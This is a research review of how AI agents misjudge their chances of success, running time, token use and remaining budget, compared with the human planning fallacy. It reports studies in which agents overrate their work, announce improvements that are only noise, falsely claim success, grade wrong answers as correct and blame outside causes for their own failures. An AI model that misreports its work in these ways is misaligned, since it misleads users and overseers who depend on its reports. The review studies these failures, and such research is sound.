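Overconfidence does harm mainly when agents use their own estimates to decide what to do. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models do this by offering them contracts for Python tasks that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined.

If p is the probability of success, the expected gain from such a contract is

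p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

so an agent that cares only about average profit should accept whenever p is above 50 percent. Suppose it states 73 percent for every task, as GPT-5.2-Codex did on average in its reviews. It expects to gain 0.46 per contract and accepts them all. If its true success rate is 35 percent, it loses 0.30 per contract on average. Over 100 contracts, it expects to earn 46 and loses 30.

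Correcting the agent's average estimate to 35 percent would make it decline every contract, which would avoid the loss of 30 but earn nothing. To make money, the agent would have to pick out the contracts it can complete, and it would earn 35 if it accepted exactly those 35. In this example, better calibration is therefore worth 0.30 per contract, and perfect discrimination is worth another 0.35.

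The cost of overconfidence depends on the contract's terms. If success paid 3 instead of 1, the agent would break even at a 25 percent chance of success. It would still accept every contract, and this time it would be right to, because it would earn 0.40 on average, although it expected 1.92. Overconfidence leads to a bad decision only when the break-even point lies between the true probability of success and the probability the agent states.

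Barkan and colleagues tested whether the models' decisions followed their estimates. They grouped the contracts by how much the model had earned so far and, within each group, found the threshold in the model's estimates that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all of every model's decisions.

The thresholds also indicate how the models valued gains and losses. At the threshold, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

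p_T × u(w + 1) + (1 − p_T) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is the agent's profit so far, p_T is its threshold and u(w) is the value it places on that profit. Suppose an agent that has earned nothing so far accepts only above 60 percent. If u(0) is 0 and u(1) is 1, then u(−1) must be −1.5, so the loss of a dollar counts one and a half times as much as the gain of one. Every model preferred more money to less and was averse to risk in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, and that the poor results came from the probabilities being too high.

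The models' caution offset some of the overconfidence, and some models learned to decline more contracts after earlier failures. But the models gave the probability and then the decision in the same reply, so they may have chosen the decision to match the number. Asking for the two in separate conversations would better test whether the estimates guide what agents do.

### Results for newer models

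Most of the models above date from 2025 or earlier. Studies published since August 2026 cover newer models, and most of these studies still find overconfidence, though how much varies widely.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chances of success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its chances by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Tmax-9B, a small model trained for such work, overestimated by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, the small general model it was built on, by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

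The repeated attempts also show how much success depends on luck. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42 percent of the easier tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 85 percent of them at least once in 32 tries. Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of success on each of these tasks would often be wrong about a single attempt. But luck cannot explain why the average estimate was 38 points too high, because lucky and unlucky attempts cancel out in the success rate.

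In some studies, agents forecast a score instead of a probability, which measures whether they overrate the quality of their work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a November test of long engineering tasks, every model forecast a higher average score than it achieved on hidden test cases. The gap ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The agents overestimated their scores even though they had been alerted to the difference between the practice and hidden cases and asked for the main risk. Where the practice and hidden cases differed by design, the agents expected to score lower on the hidden ones, but they predicted only 27 percent of the actual drop.

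The clearest exception to agents' optimism is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rate their work from 0 to 100 after rebuilding computer programs from scratch. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, scoring some runs in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

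This may not mean that Opus 5 is better at judging its own work. Its average score on these tasks was about 97 percent, which left almost no room to overestimate. When it did badly, it could still overestimate its score by a wide margin. On one program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated their work as poor and estimated scores of around 70, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

Good calibration on one kind of question does not seem to carry over to another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy when it judged whether single images were real. But it overrated its own programs. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also found that models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 routinely reported 90 to 100 percent confidence in research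 answers that were right far less often.

Newer agents also struggle to recognise faulty code. Cuadron and Gupta asked models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished implementations without telling them who had written the code. The models were right 53 percent of the time. In the same study, ten agents worked through chains of 20 programming requests and submitted their work on each when they believed it was done. Even the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, failed the hidden tests on 16 percent of the requests, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 34 percent.

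Agents that run experiments tend to be too optimistic about the results. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), research agents stated a range for the score that their next program would achieve. Depending on the set-up, the score fell within the range only 32 to 61 percent of the time, and in most set-ups the misses were mainly below it. Agents also see success in results that are mostly noise, an error similar to the winner's curse. On one task in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), rerunning the same experiment changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, yet the agents often announced improvements. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real.

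Agents judge their work far more accurately when they can check it. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 341 advanced mathematical problems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The agents could run Lean on their proofs before reporting whether they had succeeded. Of 2,969 final reports, 2,959 were correct, and the other ten were false claims of success. An agent that sees Lean's result before reporting hardly needs to judge its own work, so agents are unlikely to be this accurate on tasks without a reliable check.

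A checker cannot show whether more work would lead to success, and some agents were too pessimistic about this. Early in the project, Arnal and colleagues noticed agents giving up after spending only a small part of their $200 budget, so they began sending such agents back to work. They did this in 835 of the main runs, 118 of which ended in a valid proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 12 of the 13 runs it had tried to abandon, so it was plainly wrong to stop when it did. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in none of its 134 and may have been right to stop. The agents did not state probabilities when they gave up, and some may have stopped for reasons other than expecting to fail.

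## How AI agents misjudge time, tokens and remaining budget

AI agents are usually too optimistic about whether they will succeed, but recent ones are mostly too pessimistic about how long they will take. They are too optimistic about token use, expecting to use fewer tokens than they do. Providers bill by the token, so a run may take less time than the agent expected but cost more.

### Running time

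In the AgentTime study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents 222 tasks, from exam questions to machine-learning research, and asked how long each would take. The agents then did the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit, while a timer outside their workspace recorded the actual times.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error | Average bias |
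|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8 times | 3 times too high |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9 times | 1.4 times too high |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6 times | 1.3 times too high |

The typical error is the factor by which a forecast missed in either direction, while in the average bias, high and low misses offset each other. Dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would make them much more accurate. Fable 5.1's forecasts were only 1.3 times too high on average but typically missed by a factor of 2.6, so most of its error was scatter that no fixed correction could remove.

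The forecasts did rise roughly in proportion to the actual times. In a preliminary study, the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild computer programs, and both predicted around an hour and a half for most of them. Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average, and 64 percent of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 worked for 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1 percent of its forecasts were that close. Opus 4.8 seemed to be the better forecaster mainly because the models' usual guess happened to be close to the time it took.

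In another preliminary test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko let Claude Opus 5 and Sol read a program's documentation, or try the program out, before forecasting. This didn't make the forecasts more accurate overall, and Sol's forecasts grew longer.

Fable 5 and Sol also estimated how long tasks would take a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates for a person were about four times its forecasts for itself, and Sol's were about three times. Neither predicted that it would be faster than a person on short tasks, but on long ones the predicted advantage grew to roughly tenfold. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a complex piece of programming-language software, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person, or about two years of full-time work. Even so, the agents still tend to underestimate their own speed.

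*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 much shorter tasks, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models tended to underestimate, with median forecasts of 0.78 times the actual time for Qwen3-8B and 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B.

OLMo3-7B overestimated how long the easiest tasks would take, but its forecasts for very hard ones were 0.39 times the actual time. People also tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, but the model may have produced this pattern by guessing. Its forecasts had no meaningful correlation with the actual times (r = −0.06). Guesses that ignore the task tend to be too high for quick tasks and too low for slow ones, and tasks labeled harder generally took longer.

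Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, in which one task often took two to four times as long as the other. But GPT-5 was right about only 2 of the 11 pairs that Garikaparthi chose so that the task labelled harder was the quicker one. In one of these pairs, the beginner's programming exercise FizzBuzz took 4.7 seconds, while the supposedly simpler task of swapping two variables took 20.3.

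Garikaparthi concludes that GPT-5 estimates duration from apparent difficulty. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In four of the pairs, the two times differed by less than 10 percent, and the other three models scored close to chance. If all four models had been guessing independently, the chance of at least one doing as badly as GPT-5 would be about one in eight.

Six other tasks required several steps and tool use. GPT-5 completed each in 75 seconds or less, having overestimated the time by a factor of 5.9 to 26. GPT-4o completed only two of the six. Four of its runs lasted about ten minutes, and three of those took longer than it had forecast. So even an agent that usually overestimates its running time can be too optimistic about a run that goes badly.

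An earlier paper, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), describes a test of the planning fallacy in language models. The researchers asked models how much time to allocate to a project, with and without telling them how far similar projects had overrun, and treated too small a change in the answer as a sign of the fallacy. This tests whether models respond to past results, which matters for the strict definition, but it cannot show whether their forecasts of their own work are too high or too low.

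### Tokens

AI agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to predict their token use on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Before forecasting, the agents could explore the code and run existing tests but not fix anything. The researchers asked for a separate estimate for each stage of the work.

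All eight models underestimated both their input tokens (the text they would read) and their output tokens (the text they would write). The input forecasts were worse and stayed low even when actual use ran into the millions of tokens. The models were also poor at predicting which tasks would use the most tokens. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens.

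For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, the forecast cost more than twice as much as the task itself. GPT-5.2 forecast about as well as most of the other models, at less than 6 percent of the task's cost.

Token use is hard to predict partly because it varies when the same agent repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times per model, and the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task.

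If token use is skewed, like the driving times of Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's commuter, an agent that forecasts a typical run will underestimate its average use. This may explain part of the bias, although random variation by itself doesn't make forecasts too low.

Experts had rated each task's difficulty by how long a professional developer would need, but these ratings also predicted token use only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.32). Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

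Before a run starts, an agent's own forecast may be nearly as good as a trained predictor's. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on records of other runs and compared its forecasts with those of agents. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's forecasts of its total token use were off by 152,000 tokens on average, and the trained model's were off by 144,000. The gap widened once a run was under way, when the average error for the remaining tokens was 126,000 for GPT-5.4 and 80,000 for the trained model. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show whether GPT-5.4 still tended to underestimate.

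Agents also forecast their token use with ranges that are too narrow. On tasks that Ouyang and colleagues ran repeatedly, the ranges agents gave before starting were meant to contain the actual figure 90 percent of the time but did so only 52.7 percent of the time.

### Remaining budget

Agents can revise a forecast as they work, and someone deciding whether to let a run continue needs to know how much more it will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts made during a run with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require searching for information, software problems from SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse business. The warehouse budget covered money, storage space and simulated weeks instead of tokens.

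The researchers first recorded complete runs, then replayed each record up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or say that it could no longer succeed within the budget. Because the forecasting happened after the run, the tokens it used did not add to the task's token count.

When the models' ranges missed the true figure, they were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment (though a heading in the paper says "almost all models"). Weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in the warehouse environment, where 50.2 percent of its ranges contained the true figure. None of Qwen3-235B's ranges on the search task contained it.

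Being good at a task did not guarantee good forecasts. Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's predicted ranges contained the true figure more often. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a simple formula that assumed resource use would continue at its average rate so far. The models mostly predicted storage use better than the formula, but the formula often predicted cost as well as they did.

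The models also detected failure late. In runs that went on to fail, more than 70 percent of their estimates still rated success as possible after 60 percent of the budget had been used. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The researchers still saved some tokens by stopping runs in response to even these late warnings.

Some of this slowness may appear only in hindsight, because a run that eventually fails may still have had a good chance of success at the 60 percent mark. But hindsight doesn't explain the worst cases well. Qwen3-235B solved only 7 percent of the Sokoban puzzles, yet its first predictions scored almost exactly what it would have scored by calling every puzzle solvable. A forecaster who knew its success rate would have expected failure on nearly every puzzle.

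### Why time and token errors differ in direction

The time and token studies mostly tested different models on different tasks, which could explain some of the contrast, but probably not all of it. GPT-5 overestimated its running time in Garikaparthi's tests and underestimated its token use in Bai and colleagues'. It would be better to have the same agents forecast both time and token use on the same runs, which none of these studies did.

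Models may overestimate how long their tasks will take because they learned durations from text about people. Garikaparthi argues that training gives models a fair idea of how long tasks take humans but not of how long their own processing takes. Results on short tasks fit this idea, since GPT-5 and GPT-4o often predicted tens of seconds or minutes for replies that took a few seconds. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, the median overestimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times. Garikaparthi attributes this to the runs taking longer, which brought them closer to human durations, and not to better self-knowledge.

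The agents cannot simply be repeating human durations, because Fable 5 and Sol estimated that people would need three to four times as long as the agents themselves. They might start from a human duration and shorten it too little. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier write-up of the AgentTime project, offers some support for this explanation. It reports the largest overestimates on short tasks, where the agents estimated that they would be no faster than people. But in the main study the overestimates depended much less on task length, so the influence of human durations remains a conjecture.

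There is better evidence that agents lack a direct sense of elapsed time and instead read it from the record of their run. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs had taken, first with the full record and then with timestamps and other time cues removed. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable 5.1's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions, but typical errors were still between 1.4 and 2.0 without those questions.

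An agent forecasting a new task has no such record. That can explain why time forecasts are inaccurate, but not why they are too high. An agent that doesn't know its own speed could just as easily guess too low, as the two small open models did. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* suggests that agents underestimate how fast they generate text, which would raise their time forecasts. This is also a conjecture, and the later paper says its experiments cannot establish where the agents' time estimates come from.

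The low token forecasts may have a different cause. An agent usually sends the whole history of its run back to the model at every step, so the model reads the early material again and again. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, compares the effect to a snowball. If the first call to the model contains c tokens and each later call adds g more, the total input over n calls is

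n × c + g × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step and takes 40 calls. The last call contains 88,000 tokens, but the total input is 1.96 million. An agent that counted each piece of text once would underestimate the total by a factor of about 22. Providers charge less for text the model has recently read, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that re-read text was the largest part of the cost in Sonnet 4.5's runs.

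Re-reading would explain why the models forecast input tokens less accurately than output tokens, but it does not fully explain why they underestimated. The models Bai and colleagues tested also underestimated the tokens they would write, which re-reading does not inflate. Before most of their forecasts, the models had also seen a worked example with a total of 1.25 million input tokens, which showed how large the figure could be. Without the example, the two models that still followed the instructions underestimated even more.

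Lin and colleagues' results are stronger evidence that re-reading is not the only cause. On the SWE-bench tasks, they counted only new tokens, including in the earlier usage they gave the model, but its forecasts were still too low. The models were also too optimistic in the warehouse task, where the budget did not involve tokens.

Agents may also expect fewer steps than they will need, perhaps because their forecasts leave out failed attempts and repairs. That could make token forecasts too low even if time forecasts are too high. Suppose the agent in the example is too optimistic about the amount of work but too pessimistic about its speed. It expects 20 calls of a minute each, but the run takes 40 calls of 15 seconds each. The run therefore takes 10 minutes instead of the forecast 20. But it uses 1.96 million input tokens instead of the forecast 580,000, because doubling the number of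 calls more than triples the total.

This account fits the results, but it is also a conjecture. Researchers could test it by asking agents to forecast a run's number of steps, time per step and tokens added per step, then comparing each forecast with the actual figure from that run.

### The effect of asking for more pessimism

Telling AI agents to be more pessimistic in general would make many of their time forecasts less accurate. Agents overestimate their chance of success, so lowering their success estimates would usually help, as would raising their token forecasts. But they would also raise their time forecasts, which are often too high already. In the AgentTime study, 83 percent of Sol's time forecasts were too high, as were 66 percent of Astra's and 63 percent of Fable 5.1's. If Sol predicted 15 minutes for a 6-minute task and then doubled its forecast to be safe, its error would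 grow from 9 minutes to 24.

These studies did not test such an instruction, and an agent might apply it to some forecasts and not others. It would be safer to correct each quantity separately, using that agent's own errors. Sol's time forecasts are too long, for example, while the token forecasts of the models in Bai and colleagues' study were too low.

A time limit should be well above the expected time, even if the agent's forecasts are usually too long, because it has to stop stuck runs without cutting off successful runs that are unusually slow.

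## Cognitive causes in people and in agents

Psychologists have traced people's optimistic forecasts to particular habits of thought and have designed remedies to counter them. Since AI agents also overestimate their chance of success, it is tempting to try the same remedies on them. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A certain habit of thought makes people's forecasts too optimistic.
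2. The same habit makes agents' forecasts too optimistic.
3. A remedy that counters the habit in people should therefore help agents too.

Similar errors do not establish the second premise, because they can have different causes. Two bathroom scales may both read three kilos too low, one because of a worn spring and the other because it stands on thick carpet. Moving both to a hard floor corrects only the second.

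People's and agents' errors are also only partly similar. Someone who overlooks setbacks should overestimate their chance of success and underestimate how long the work will take. Recent agents overestimate their chance of success too, but they mostly overestimate how long their runs will take. Agents could still be overlooking setbacks if they also underestimated their own speed by enough to hide the effect on their time estimates, but their overconfidence about success is not enough evidence that they do.

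To support the second premise, researchers would have to find the habit in agents and show that changing it changes their forecasts. A remedy might work even if the premise were false. For example, a prompt that makes an agent more cautious about everything will reduce its overconfidence whatever the cause. So if a human remedy helps an agent, that is only weak evidence that the agent shares the human cause.

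### Planning from one smooth scenario

People often predict when they will finish by imagining how the work will go. In their third study, Buehler and colleagues recorded students, each alone in a room, saying every thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. The 67 audible recordings contained 247 thoughts. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about plans for the work, such as when to start typing, 15 percent were about the deadline, 7 percent were about past projects, and only 3 percent were about what might go wrong.

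These recordings show what the students were thinking about, but not whether those thoughts made them optimistic. Students who finished late had said much the same things as those who finished on time. People's reports can also leave out things that influence their forecasts. In the fourth study, the researchers gave students either one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students given two weeks predicted that they would finish in 7.9 days, and those given one week predicted 3.9, so the deadline clearly affected their forecasts. Yet only 4 percent of the students mentioned it when they wrote down their thoughts, perhaps because it seemed too obvious.

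The fifth study tested whether a plan would have the same effect on someone else. The researchers asked 123 other students to predict when a particular student from the fourth study would finish the tutorial. These observers all saw that student's forecast, along with the thoughts the student had written down while forecasting, their record of finishing similar work, or both.

| | Students doing the tutorial | Observers shown the thoughts | Observers shown the record | Observers shown both |
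|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 5.5 days | 8.0 days | 8.8 days | 8.7 days |
| Mentioned plans | 93% | 37% | 17% | 34% |
| Mentioned possible problems | 10% | 59% | 34% | 37% |
| Mentioned past results | 2% | 5% | 73% | 66% |
| Mentioned the student's character | 0% | 27% | 24% | 22% |

The tutorial students took 6.8 days on average, so they had been too optimistic and the observers too pessimistic. A smooth plan alone does not seem enough to make a forecaster optimistic, because the observers who saw only the student's thoughts were only slightly less pessimistic than the other observers, and most of them thought of possible problems. This was not a strong test, since the thoughts they read were brief, averaging about one per student, but it suggests that the optimism comes less from the plan itself than from being the one who makes it. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the tutorial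 students were absorbed in working out how to finish, while the observers were judging whether the forecast was believable.

The closest evidence for agents concerns models that settle on an answer too early. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that two models wrote before answering questions. They cut off each piece of reasoning at eleven points, from beginning to end, and made the model answer immediately each time. If the early answers matched the final one, the model had settled on its answer before doing the reasoning.

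Reasoning written after such an early commitment contained more logical flaws on all four sets of questions. On common-sense questions, it had 0.47 flaws per answer, compared with 0.17 when the model moved towards its answer gradually. The difference was much smaller on two of the other sets, at about a tenth. The pattern also appeared among correct answers alone, so wrong answers do not fully explain it.

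Gai and colleagues showed that models can commit to an answer early and then produce reasoning that does little to change it. But the study measured commitment to an answer, not the model's stated chance of being right, and high confidence may be justified when a model answers an easy question immediately. The models were also answering questions, not planning and carrying out long tasks.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer, which is closer to the human habit. But a patch cannot be the main cause of the overconfidence they found, because the models were already overconfident before any patch existed.

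While reading the task and the code, the models may have formed a plan in which everything goes smoothly. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a model estimated a 72 percent chance of success because the issue was clear, the error message pointed to the problem, and the fix followed existing patterns, but the patch failed. The model's reasoning resembles the students' plans, but in the dark-mode example the model named the main risk before the run. Buehler and colleagues counted how often students mentioned plans and problems, but none of the agent studies did the same for agents.

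An early plan may raise an agent's confidence, but that confidence usually doesn't last. Confidence estimates fell during 71 percent of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's, including runs that later succeeded.

This cause is therefore plausible in agents but untested. Agents' low token forecasts are consistent with it, but also with several other explanations. To test it directly, researchers could have agents write a detailed plan before a random half of their estimates and check whether those estimates are higher than the rest.

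### Past results ignored or misremembered

People might underestimate a task because they ignore what they remember about similar ones, or because they remember those tasks as shorter than they were. The remedy depends on the cause, since people who ignore accurate memories need a reason to use them, while those who misremember need the correct figures.

The tutorial study offers evidence that people ignore what they remember. Students said they typically finished similar assignments 1.3 days before the deadline. One group described this record just before forecasting, and the researchers told them to keep it in mind. They still predicted they would finish the tutorial in 5.3 days, almost the same as the 5.5 days predicted by students who had not yet been asked about the past. An exercise that made students apply their record to the tutorial did remove the average bias.

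However, the record would have predicted completion times for the tutorial poorly. A student who followed it exactly would have predicted 5.7 days with the one-week deadline and 12.7 with the two-week deadline. The students took 4.3 and 9.1 days, so those predictions would have been 1.4 and 3.6 days too long. Across all the groups, the students' own forecasts were only 0.4 and 1.2 days too short. They were right to expect to do better than usual, but they overestimated the improvement.

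The psychologists Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued instead in 2005 that people do draw on past tasks when forecasting, but remember them as shorter than they were. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) supported this with two experiments. People made similar errors when estimating past and future durations. Experience with a task affected both kinds of estimate in the same way, as did a delay before estimating. The tendency to underestimate disappeared when the task was new.

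The result for new tasks fits the memory explanation better than the scenario explanation. Someone who has never done a task cannot misremember how long it took. They can still imagine a smooth plan for it, so if such plans were the whole cause of underestimation, people should underestimate new tasks too.

The tendency to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones also appears in memory. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found it in people's memories and predictions of tasks lasting from 1 to 15 minutes. The errors changed from overestimates to underestimates at about two minutes.

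These parallels don't prove that faulty memories cause faulty forecasts. People may judge both the past and the future from a general impression of the task, which would produce the same errors in both. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, by Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), comes closer to a causal test, because giving people actual durations made their forecasts more accurate. But the durations could also help people who had only a general impression of the task and no memory of it to correct. In one experiment, the durations were other people's average times, so they did more than correct a person's own memory.

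Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler, two of the psychologists who ran the student studies, published a comment on the 2005 paper. The title of the reply by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie refers to memory bias and "its coexistence with the planning fallacy", and it seems reasonable to conclude that the two coexist. The tutorial students remembered finishing close to their deadlines but still predicted they would finish earlier, so a belief that they usually finished early cannot explain their forecasts. Misremembering may matter more for estimates of working time on short tasks. It falls outside the strict definition of the planning fallacy, as does the developers' misjudgment of AI tools.

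Most agents cannot make either mistake in the way people do, because they have no memory of earlier runs unless someone supplies one. Kaddour and colleagues' models had no earlier results, so they could not neglect them as people do. Supplying past results might still help, but only by giving the agent new information.

Some agents do have a memory, often one they write themselves. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, studied agents that save each question with their answer and a grade, then consult similar entries later. In everyday use, agents have no answer key, so they have to grade their own work. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 percent of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent.

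The researchers found even more generous grading when an agent turned 1,534 questions into database queries. The agent answered 54 percent of the questions correctly, but it marked 76 percent of its wrong queries as correct, along with 90 percent of its right ones. Out of 100 typical questions, it would therefore mark about 84 as correct, including 35 of the 46 it got wrong. If it used the grades in its memory as a base rate, its next forecast would start 30 percentage points too high.

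The wrong entries also led to more errors. Before each new query, the agent looked up the four most similar past ones, and it made more mistakes when more of the entries marked correct were wrong. It then marked many of the new mistakes as correct too. Using a model of this process, Asadolahi and colleagues estimated that 28 percent of the entries marked correct would have been wrong without the feedback, compared with the actual 42 percent. The agent still did slightly better with this unreliable memory than without one, when it answered 52.4 percent of the questions correctly.

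Regrading the factual answers with other models helped little, because those models tended to overrate the same answers. The correlation between grades and true correctness rose from 0.22 to only 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, but to 0.81 when the checker looked up the facts. Recalibrating the grades could not help either, because it cannot separate right and wrong answers that have the same grade.

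For the database queries, the researchers looked for signs of failure that they could detect without an answer key. They lowered the grade if a query failed to run, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. This raised the agent's accuracy to 56.9 percent.

Self-graded memories, like biased human memories, can make the past look better than it was. But a person misjudges how long a task took after experiencing all of it, while an agent that grades itself never learns whether its answer was right. There is good evidence that agents' records can be distorted, but the effect on their forecasts is untested. Asadolahi and colleagues measured how often the agent was right, not how often it expected to be, and they did not study memories of time.

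A self-written memory can also make an agent too cautious. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 256 invented tasks, each offering a choice of two tools. A log showed that the better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent. In a scripted run, the better tool failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the log before choosing a tool.

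Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time after reading the lesson, versus 0.4 percent after reading an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki found no comparable effect when the worse tool had succeeded by luck. The lessons therefore exaggerated chance failures but not chance successes, which is the opposite of an optimistic bias in memory.

The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and reached 35 percentage points in one. In the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was below 10 points. The effect averaged 4 points when the log included a statement that failures were independent and 18 when it did not. Without that statement, avoiding a tool that has just failed may be reasonable, because the fault might still be there.

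The instructions for writing the lesson also mattered. After a failure, the model normally had to suggest ways to recover, which encourages it to recommend a change even when none is needed. When Nakayashiki used the same instructions after successes and failures, and let the model say that nothing needed to change, the fresh session chose the worse tool only 3.1 percent of the time.

### Blaming past delays on one-off events

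People can remember past delays accurately and still think them irrelevant. Someone who blames last month's late report on a burst pipe sees no reason to expect this month's to be late. Buehler and colleagues proposed that people attribute their delays to external, temporary or project-specific causes, which makes the delays seem unlikely to recur.

In their third study, the researchers asked students to explain why they had once finished a project late and why a friend had done so. Raters scored the explanations on seven-point scales. The students' explanations for their own delays were 0.9 points more temporary and 0.6 points more specific than those for their friends' delays. They were also 0.5 points more external, but that difference was not statistically significant.

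The tutorial study gave similar results. Students who finished later than they had predicted rated their reasons as 1.5 points more temporary and 1.1 points more specific than punctual students rated theirs, but not significantly more external. The paper's summary also calls students' explanations relatively external, but the evidence for this is weak.

The students may have been right about what caused their delays. In the third study, they chose which late project to describe and may have picked an unusual one. In the tutorial study, the late students may really have had less predictable lives. The students also gave their explanations after making their forecasts, so neither study shows that the explanations made the forecasts optimistic.

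Agents in the usual tests have no memory of past delays, so they cannot explain them away. But researchers have studied how agents explain failures they can see. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed work with ambiguous causes. In one, an agent asked to "clean up" some code deleted parts of it, and either the vague request or the agent's failure to check could be to blame.

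The researchers showed each model the same record twice. One prompt told the model that it had done the work itself, and the other told it that it was reviewing another agent's work. Each time, the model had to blame either the agent or something outside it. The table shows how often each model chose the outside cause.

| Model | Work for a user, judged as its own | Work for a user, judged as a reviewer | Work with another agent, judged as its own | Work with another agent, judged as a reviewer |
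|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 6% | 57% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 4% | 63% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15% | 4% | 61% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | 20% | 65% | 39% |
| QwQ-32B | 23% | 8% | 68% | 47% |

All six models made more excuses for work they believed was their own, but each usually accepted the blame when the work was for a user. GPT-5.1 did so in 95 of 100 cases, which doesn't look like a strong tendency to excuse itself.

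The role in the prompt may explain part of the difference, since a model playing a reviewer might look harder for faults. Li and colleagues also measured only whether the blame was external, which is where the human evidence is weakest. They did not ask whether the cause was temporary or specific to the task, the judgments that would matter most for the next forecast. The models also did not make any forecasts.

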